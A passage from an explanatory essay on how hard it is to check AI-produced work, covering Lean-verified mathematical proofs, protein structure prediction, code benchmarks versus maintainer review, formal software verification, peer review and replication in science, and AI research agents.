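| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | 9 lines | 199 pages |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines | about 15,000 pages |
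| The Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 lines | (statement only) |

The result in the first row, which OpenAI's model proved, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. The gap between finding and checking is very large here, since anyone who knows Lean can read the nine lines. The result in the second row is harder to check. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry, and the classification lists all of them, including 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 24 days. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, so the agents also had to define them. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

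Buzzard writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it. If the agents had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false and could not be proved. This reasoning works only for definitions that are too narrow. If one entry on the list were so broad that it covered every group, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. Axiom's proof needs hundreds of thousands of lines, so an error that crude is unlikely, but somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines to rule out subtler ones.

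Models make mistakes of this kind when they translate mathematics into Lean. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that began with defective formal statements, which needed several repairs before the final, machine-checked version.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of those problems and special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on fewer than one in ten.

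Finding these proofs was cheap. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that they took an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's top subscription service. Leech and colleagues convert this, "very very roughly", to between $100 and $1,000 per result, not counting failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost the same, the total would be about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, which is still less than most universities pay a researcher for two months. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had estimated that finding ten earlier results cost roughly $2,000 in total. The model then wrote a Lean proof of each.

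The October release was less complete, and published counts of its Lean proofs differ. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure as 300 results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. Buzzard's count on 12 November was 290. For about 38 of those, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from partway through the paper. That leaves about 250 manuscripts, a little over a third, with a machine-checked main theorem. Buzzard expects the formal statements to match the papers, but in many cases nobody had yet checked.

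The first errors appeared within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and therefore a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

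Three withdrawals and 14 repairs out of 722 come to 2.4%, but this counts only the errors found in the first few days, when some manuscripts had not been read by anyone. OpenAI's description of the release, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warned that some of the results without a Lean proof "could have issues". Some of the papers also depend on one another. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, but it relies on two other papers from the release that Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed.

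About 470 manuscripts still have no machine-checked main theorem. If a specialist needed two weeks to read each one, reading them all would take about 38,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work. All 4,000 attempts took 12,000 hours of model time. The two weeks are a guess, but even at half that figure, checking would take longer than finding.

For any one person, finding a proof is still much harder than checking it. Specialists had failed to solve many of these problems for decades, but they could check a solution in weeks. This reverses when a cheap model produces the proofs and people have to read them. Signal Desk reports Buzzard's three options: read work that may be incorrect, wait for others to read it, or wait for a Lean proof. Waiting for Lean may turn out to be the quickest, since it shifts the work back to the generator. OpenAI has said it will add more formal proofs as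 it obtains them.

### Reading ordinary proofs

Until then, people and models have to judge the rest by reading. In spring 2025 models were very poor at this. When they graded several models' attempts at that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, they gave up to 20 times as many points as expert graders had.

Graders have since improved a great deal. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) cites research in which models classified proofs as right or wrong almost as well as humans, though they may do worse on their own solutions. But even the best graders still accept many invalid proofs, as the tests on advanced problems described earlier showed.

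Petrov and colleagues worked around this when they needed correct proofs for their own study. They used only problems with known final answers, so an open model, gpt-oss-120b, only had to check that the answer matched and that the argument had no holes. They compared this filter's results on 200 solutions with verdicts on the full proofs from GPT-5.4, a stronger model, and people settled the disagreements. The filter was 93.5% accurate, but people didn't review the cases where both models agreed, so that figure leaves out any mistakes the two shared.

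Models are more useful when they look for errors that a person can confirm. If a model reports that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, the counterexample is a certificate of the error. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real, though he doesn't know how many it missed.

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a larger version in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Gehrunger and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems of papers on the preprint server arXiv and search for explicit counterexamples, then had each counterexample verified and sorted by severity.

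| Most serious problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major error, so that a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Literal gap, but the intended claim is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |

The later rate of major errors comes from only two papers. At the earlier rate there would have been about eight, and two or fewer would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Minor errors also nearly halved, so the drop is probably real. Gehrunger thinks the likely reason is that authors had begun running their own AI checks before posting. Another possible reason is that more of the newer papers contain AI-written arguments, whose errors a model may find harder to see.

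A search for counterexamples also can't expose a flawed proof of a true theorem, because no counterexample exists. In one of Castillo-Ramirez's own papers, the model found a mistake in the proof of a theorem that, according to its review, still seemed to hold. The share of papers containing an invalid argument is therefore likely higher than Gehrunger's figures.

### A proof that nobody has understood

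In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes reliable because many people read, doubt, simplify, teach and reuse it. They thought long mechanical verifications could never go through this process. A month after OpenAI's release, DeMillo and Lipton applied the argument to AI in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They call the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics and write that an unreadable machine-made proof "fails to function as a proof at all".

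DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to prove flawless theorems about definitions that are subtly wrong, which is a good objection. Mathematicians had a similar problem with Leonhard Euler's formula, which relates the corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces: V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubic hollow inside gives 4. Euler had no definition that excluded such shapes, and mathematicians took another hundred years to settle on one.

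Buzzard's tests address the same problem, but he treats it as a job people can finish. Reading definitions is usually much quicker than reading a proof, and the formal version at least records which definition the proof used, whereas Euler's readers had to guess. DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that, for interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". When they wrote this, Lean had already accepted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups.

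DeMillo and Lipton also write that anyone relying on Lean must trust the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system and the AI model that wrote the proof. The model doesn't belong on this list, since the kernel checks the proof whatever its source. The other items do, and the bug in July showed that the risk is real. They attribute nanoda's failure to blind spots it shared with Lean. Lean's notes attribute it to an unrelated bug. That explanation is more reassuring, because if the checkers' bugs are unrelated, every independent checker makes a false proof harder to construct.

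The worry about scale is harder to answer. In ordinary logic, a single false statement lets you prove anything, so one bad lemma in a shared library could undermine everything built on it. Developers can rerun old proofs after fixing a kernel bug, but only once someone has noticed the bug, and the people who notice such bugs have limited time.

Human readers miss errors too. Many mathematicians had worked on the classification over decades, yet Axiom reported that its agents exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, when they formalised it. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged major errors in about 6% of the papers on arXiv, which journals may not yet have refereed. Mathematicians eventually find many mistakes, especially in results that people use, but a paper with few readers gets little of this checking.

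DeMillo and Lipton's last objection applies even if the definitions and the checker are perfect. They write that if a graduate student can't extract a new way of thinking from a proof, its usefulness is "effectively zero". This is an overstatement, since mathematicians often use a theorem without having read its proof. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta function result turns many conditional theorems into unconditional ones, and that four other papers in the release cite it. Knowing that something is true also tells people where to look, and simpler proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false appeared within days of the first. Not all of the manuscripts are opaque. Signal Desk reports that the Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman saw existing techniques used in ingenious ways, although Brendan Hassett of Brown University said that the write-up he knew best made little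 sense on a quick read.

Still, the objection is right that a Lean check gives mathematicians very little insight into why a theorem holds. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) takes a similar view of the 1979 paper. Someone still has to connect a formal result to what mathematicians meant and decide whether it matters, though many people took the success of programs like Lean as a refutation of the paper. The number of checked theorems no longer depends on how many people are willing to prove them.

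The Navier–Stokes result shows that a formal proof can establish that a theorem is true without checking the written argument people read to understand it. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that the company also fully formalised its result. But *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one. A model that has to translate a written proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts a proof of the result, so it can change the argument along the way.

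If they are right, the theorem is still proved, because any valid proof of the right statement is enough. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to know why the equations blow up and would naturally read the paper to find out, because Lean has checked a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That result is about a single method that works on every text, so it doesn't stop a specialist from comparing one paper with its code.

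Developers could also select for proofs that people can follow. Petrov and colleagues compared correct proofs of 382 competition problems for qualities such as conciseness and simplicity. Most of these qualities were only weakly related to a model's accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times longer than necessary. Asking models for shorter or simpler proofs worked, but often lowered accuracy somewhat. Rewarding a generator only for correct proofs therefore does little to encourage clear ones.

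### Checking by results in biology

Other sciences rarely have a proof to check, so researchers often judge a method they can't follow by whether its results are right. Physicists may soon have to combine checking proofs with checking results. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) suggests testing long machine-made proofs numerically, or rederiving manageable pieces by familiar methods.

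The best-known case is predicting the shape of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and working out its shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, using millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as an explanation. Every two years, a contest called CASP gives teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of around 90 comparable to a laboratory result.

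This is a strong test because the generator couldn't have seen the answers and the comparison requires no understanding of how the program works. But it measures accuracy on a few dozen proteins, whereas a Lean check applies to the individual proof. DeepMind has since published more than 200 million predicted structures, roughly a thousand for every one determined in a laboratory. If 95% were right, 10 million would be wrong. AlphaFold 2 gives each part of a structure a confidence score, which helps users find the doubtful parts, but the score is also a prediction.

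The proteins in the contest are also a biased sample, since they are the ones whose shape a laboratory could determine. Some proteins have no fixed shape, and others switch between several as they work, so a single predicted structure can match the laboratory's answer and still leave out how the protein behaves. A correct shape also doesn't explain why the chain folds that way, and a high average score is little help in predicting where the method will fail on proteins unlike those in the test.

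## Is judging code easier than writing it?

Some judgments about code take seconds, because anyone can run a program and see what it does, but others are harder than writing the code. Suppose an online shop asks a programmer or a model for a feature that applies discount codes at checkout. The table ranks five things the shop may want to know, with rough guesses at the effort each takes to find out.

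| Question | How to find out | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | Run it | Seconds |
| Does it pass the tests? | Run the tests | Seconds, once someone has written them |
| Does it do what the shop needs? | Ask someone who knows the shop's rules, then watch customers use it | Hours to weeks |
| Can other programmers change it later? | Have an experienced programmer read it | An hour for an opinion, months to be sure |
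| Is it secure? | Search for flaws, or prove that there are none | No upper limit |

If a feature takes an hour to review, reviewing it is faster than having a programmer write it in three hours, but takes thirty times as long as having a model write it in two minutes. Running tests is quicker than review, but tests cover only what their author thought of. If nobody asked whether a discount code that expires on Friday should work until midnight in the shop's time zone or the customer's, no test will check it.

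### Passing the tests and being accepted

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real requests to fix software, scores a fix by running tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked people to judge such fixes instead. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four programmers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They weren't told which were which.

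The maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and scaled the models' results to match. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24 points higher than their adjusted scores from maintainers and 35 points higher than their unadjusted ones.

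Some of the complaints were about style or the project's conventions. In other cases the fix passed every test but didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. METR got very similar results with a more lenient standard, which counted a fix as good enough if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

As models improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of fixes that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many more of the rejected ones failed only on code quality. Maintainers' scores also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference mostly disappears when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release.

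The models in the study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a fix after review. The maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks they normally rely on. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rates are out of date. Despite these limits, the rates are good evidence that a test score can greatly overstate how much of the work people would accept.

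Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of coding benchmarks, explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different change that solves the same problem. METR checked a small sample of fixes that had failed the tests and found a valid fix for only one of 27 issues.

Sometimes the tests are sound but the program that reads their results is broken. Yin and colleagues audited 267 tasks from existing benchmarks for VerifierBench and discarded 45, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those 37, the software counted a skipped test as a pass. Three SWE-bench tasks had faults that meant a fix that changed nothing could pass.

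### Having a model write the checks

A developer with no tests can ask a model to write them. VerifierBench, released in October 2026, measures how well this works. The programs that the 19 models wrote were much better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. The benchmark's main score is the sum of those two rates minus 100, so a program that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.1, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 54.0, and the weakest model scored 10.6. Opus 4.8 reached 66.2 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the best result of all 36 combinations of model and tool.

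The results depended heavily on how many ways there were to do a task correctly. On average, the programs accepted 79% of correct solutions when the task was to call the right function with the right values, 40% when it was to change code, and 28% when it was to change the state of a system, such as by cancelling a customer's order.

For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to check fixes to the web framework Django. The program rejected any change to certain source files, although the task allowed such changes. GPT-6 Astra had tested the program, but only with a fix to a file that the program allowed, so the test passed. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. Yin and colleagues recommend varying a correct solution in every way the task permits and confirming that each version still passes.

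They also included solutions designed to trick the verifier. On coding tasks, the programs from 17 of the 19 models accepted none of these, but those models' overall scores on coding tasks ranged from −26 to 77. Rejecting every trick solution doesn't show that a verifier is accurate, because one that rejects all solutions would do the same.

### Finding faults by reading

METR's study also measures how reliably people judge code by reading it. Its maintainers accepted 68% of 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. If the projects were right, the maintainers' false rejection rate was 32%. Most of the disagreement was about details, since the maintainers rated these fixes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, and two competent maintainers may want different things.

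Missed bugs are harder to measure, because someone has to know where the bugs are. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI compared paid human reviewers with a model they had trained to critique code. The model caught more bugs than the reviewers, and on naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who used the model's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

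Reading code is least effective at finding faults that lie in the design rather than in any one line. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, describes such a case in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*. Its engineers tried to prove that accounts would always hold enough money to pay their fees, and found a bug in the rules within a few weeks, before anyone had started writing the code.

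### Reported flaws and secure software

Security is the hardest of the five properties to check because a claim that code is secure covers every input, including the ones an attacker would choose. But if someone reports that a certain file crashes an image viewer, a maintainer can check by opening the file. This makes large-scale searches for flaws practical. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects, at some 7,000 points where outside data enters the software, and grades each attempt by the worst crash the model can cause.

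In 2026, AI models began finding software flaws faster than people could check and repair them. Anthropic had its Claude Mythos Preview model search 281 open-source projects, and it reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these by 22 May and confirmed 1,726, so about 9% were false alarms. Maintainers had fixed 97. If the same share of the unreviewed reports is real, they contain about 19,000 more flaws. The true number could well be lower, since the firms may have started with the most convincing reports.

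Maintainers have also had to deal with a wave of poor AI-written bug reports, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. A report with a file that triggers the crash takes minutes to confirm, while a vague suspicion can take hours to dismiss. But some maintainers preferred to get reports sooner, and the company reported 1,129 flaws without further checks.

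Fixing a bug takes more understanding than confirming that it exists. An Anthropic agent searched more than 100 Python packages and found a real bug in a NumPy function that generates random numbers, but the fix it proposed was wrong. The researchers traced the error to a numerically unstable calculation and repaired the function themselves.

Even many good repairs don't prove that no flaws are left. Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in proofs about software, gives the example of a Linux function that reads data from USB video cameras. People reported a flaw in 2008 that let it write outside its own area of memory, and another of the same kind in 2024.

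Some flaws don't cause a crash. If the shop's website shows customers one another's invoices, the software may be running exactly as its programmers wrote it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls flaws like this logic bugs, where the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect them. Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Logic bugs are also harder to confirm than crashes, because someone who knows the unwritten rule has to agree that the software broke it.

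### Proving that a program cannot fail

Formal verification is meant to rule out a whole class of flaws at once by proving that a program always meets its specification. Software such as Lean or Rocq checks the proof.

Suppose the shop's specification is that a discounted price is never below zero and never above the original price. For a price of p cents and a discount of d per cent, the program calculates p × (100 − d) / 100. If d is between 0 and 100, simple algebra shows that the result is between 0 and p. This proof covers every price, whereas tests cover only the prices someone tried.

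But many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can't hold anything above 2,147,483,647. If the price is over $214,748.36 and there is no discount, multiplying the price in cents by 100 exceeds this limit, and on most computers the result becomes a large negative number. An attempt to prove the real program correct would fail at this step, exposing a bug that ordinary prices would never trigger.

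Even so, a program that ignores every discount code and charges the full price would satisfy the shop's specification.

For decades, formal verification cost too much for nearly all software. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls everything else on a computer), which researchers in Australia verified in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change this, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than code written by hand.

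Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far, a collaboration with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. All of them already used fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each library has one or more small test programs that pass the input to part of its code. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs end normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing could never try them all.

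Work on the proofs took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives their length as about 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a billion. While working on the proofs, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, so some of the proofs apply to the repaired code. It could not complete proofs for some test programs.

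The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, and they assume that the hardware never malfunctions and that a mathematical description of Linux is accurate. They also apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few laptops use, so most laptops would run a different compiled version. *Pre-QED* (2026), which uses the published proofs, deals with the problem of describing a program's surroundings accurately. The proofs don't establish that the libraries give correct results, so an image library that turned every photograph into a black square would still pass.

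"It never crashes" is an unusually easy specification to write, since the same sentence works for all 239 programs. More useful guarantees are much harder to state. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of code from the messaging app Signal, including that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, but the result also depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description that people have to trust or read. At 200 lines an hour, one careful reading would take more than three weeks of full-time work. The proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

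It also matters whether a proof is about the program itself or a simplified model of it. Category Labs first proved its fee property for a model of its rules, and only later proved that the real code behaves the same way. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate a software package into Lean and got 16 repairs from a couple of short prompts. They write that the bugs were real but that such a run doesn't show whether the code is correct, because that depends on the model and the specification. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which covers verifying a small teaching operating system called xv6 with AI agents, counts the definitions that its main theorems depend on, so readers know which parts of the 1.6 million lines they have to trust.

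Sometimes developers can test a specification. OpenNET reports that Anthropic also had Claude write an interpreter for part of the Python language and prove that it follows a formal description of how Python's standard interpreter behaves. To test this description, the team ran 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the differences were known edge cases.

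## Why is it hard to judge research claims?

A programmer who doubts a piece of code can usually run it, but few research claims can be tested so quickly. Suppose a psychologist claims that a daily nap improves memory in people over 70. The claim takes a minute to state, but testing it properly might take 400 volunteers and two years. Someone who wants to be sure of it has to do that work, even if the psychologist didn't.

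Reading a psychologist's paper on whether naps improve memory is much quicker than running the study, but the reader sees only what the psychologist chose to report. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Suppose naps don't affect memory, and the psychologist gave the volunteers 20 unrelated memory tests. There is about a 64% chance that at least one test gives a significant result. If the paper mentions only that test, it looks like a paper by someone who ran a single test and found a real effect. A mathematics paper, by contrast, contains the argument its referee has to check.

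People want research to be important as well as correct. The claim about naps could be true but already well known, or the effect could be real but too small to matter. Experts often disagree about whether a result is important.

### Two committees for the same papers

Most journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which a few researchers read a paper and recommend whether to publish it. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much the verdict depends on who does the reading. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues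 (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, give these results:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less about the best work. One committee highlighted 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common. *The Review Lottery* (2026) describes a way to estimate this noise from ordinary review records, and its simulation with three reviewers per paper matches the 2021 figure.

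The table can be used to estimate roughly how often each committee was wrong. If a quarter of the papers deserved acceptance and the committees made their mistakes independently, the numbers fit committees that accept about 65% of the deserving papers and 9% of the others. About 72% of the papers they accept would then deserve it. Real papers don't divide neatly into deserving and undeserving, and the committees may share mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree and still be wrong.

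To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into the reviewers' shared view of the paper's quality, the reviewer's general harshness, and that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. Once they had removed harshness, personal opinion accounted for half of the remaining variation. They also counted citations seven years later and found no significant correlation with scores among accepted papers. Among rejected papers that were published elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This may be a little harsh, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to see, and citations are a crude measure of importance.

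Authors don't seem to judge their own papers much better. In a 2021 survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but about 26% were accepted. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

### Planted errors

To measure how many mistakes reviewers miss, researchers at the BMJ, a British medical journal, added errors to papers. In 1998 they put eight weaknesses into one paper, and reviewers commented on an average of two. A later study used reports of three randomised trials, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, 418 to 522 reviewers read each report, and on average they found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors.

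A paper normally has several reviewers, which helps. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of finding any given error, all three will miss it 34% of the time, so about three of the nine major errors would still get through. More would get through if some errors are harder to see than others. But a reviewer who finds two fatal errors may recommend rejection without listing the rest, so the averages probably understate what reviewers noticed. Attempts to improve peer review have had mixed results in trials, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*.

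### Repeating the study

A more reliable check is replication, which means running a study again with new participants or samples. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a significant result. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should have succeeded. Only 35 did, and the effects in the replications were on average about half as large as in the originals.

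Later replication projects in other fields also had many failures. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large, and 13 (62%) replicated. A cancer biology project that finished in 2021 set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers, but after eight years it had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect, the new effect was typically 85% smaller. None of the 193 experiments had been described in enough detail to repeat without asking the original authors.

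A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false, since the new study may differ in some way that matters. But these rates suggest that reviewers at good journals accepted many false or exaggerated claims, which took years of work to identify.

### Predicting which results will hold up

People can partly predict which findings will replicate without rerunning the studies. Several replication projects ran prediction markets, in which researchers traded contracts that paid out if a given study replicated. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the price implies a 70% chance of replication. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues combined the forecasts for 103 findings, about half of which had replicated. The market forecasts were correct 73% of the time, and those from a simple survey of the same kind of researchers were correct 71% of the time. In a 2020 study, people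 without a PhD in psychology did slightly better than chance. Their predictions were correct 59% of the time when they read a short description of each experiment, and 67% when they also had information about the strength of the evidence.

A few minutes of reading therefore gives some of the information a replication would, with far less work. Suppose half of a field's claims are true, and a forecaster judges 73% of the true claims and 73% of the false ones correctly. Then 73% of the claims the forecaster expects to hold up will be true. This is accurate enough to help decide which studies to repeat first, but too unreliable for deciding which drug to prescribe.

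Statistical models predict replication about as well as people do. In 2019 Adam Altmejd and colleagues trained one on 131 replications, using facts such as the sample size and the strength of the original result, and it was right about 70% of the time. Language models have beaten experts at a related task. In a 2024 study led by Xiaoliang Luo and Bradley Love, neuroscientists and language models read two versions of an abstract, one with its result altered, and had to choose the original. The models averaged 81% and the experts 63%. But the correct choice was the result the paper had reported, so a model could do well by predicting what researchers tend to publish, including results that don't replicate.

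### Judging proposals before anyone has done the work

People often have to choose between research ideas before there are any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can make such choices in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, with four reading each one. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

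Before discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, researchers who reported strong confidence agreed with people outside the discussion 68% of the time. The team kept only confident preferences where the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers were estimated to agree with those labels 77% of the time.

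The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. This is weak evidence of skill, because even if the models' preferences were unrelated to the researchers', we would expect the best of 19 to match about 60% of the 92 labels by luck. It is a little more encouraging that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. All the other models scored close enough to 50% that chance could explain their results.

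Part of the problem is that the models judged how well each proposal answered the question Claude had written it for, even though the instructions told judges not to focus on this. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies only about four matches on the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs.

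The comparison with people also has limits. The team chose the 92 pairs because a researcher had a strong view about them, so the 77% doesn't apply to proposals in general. Unlike the models, the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague. Ten people may not represent the whole field.

A model that matched the labels well could save researchers time by predicting what they would prefer, but it would not show that the preferred proposals lead to better research, because nobody carried them out. Agreement between experts is good evidence that they aren't choosing at random, but they may share mistaken assumptions. Recordings of the discussions show why they differed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about earlier work. More careful reading would fix these. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well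 a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. An experiment could settle a disagreement about facts, but not one about how much novelty matters.

### When the original authors are the judges

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each one to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. An author of each original paper, and so an unusually well-qualified judge, then reviewed the agent's work.

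The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One agent was asked to find a way to detect when new data differs from the data a model is used to. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in similar ways.

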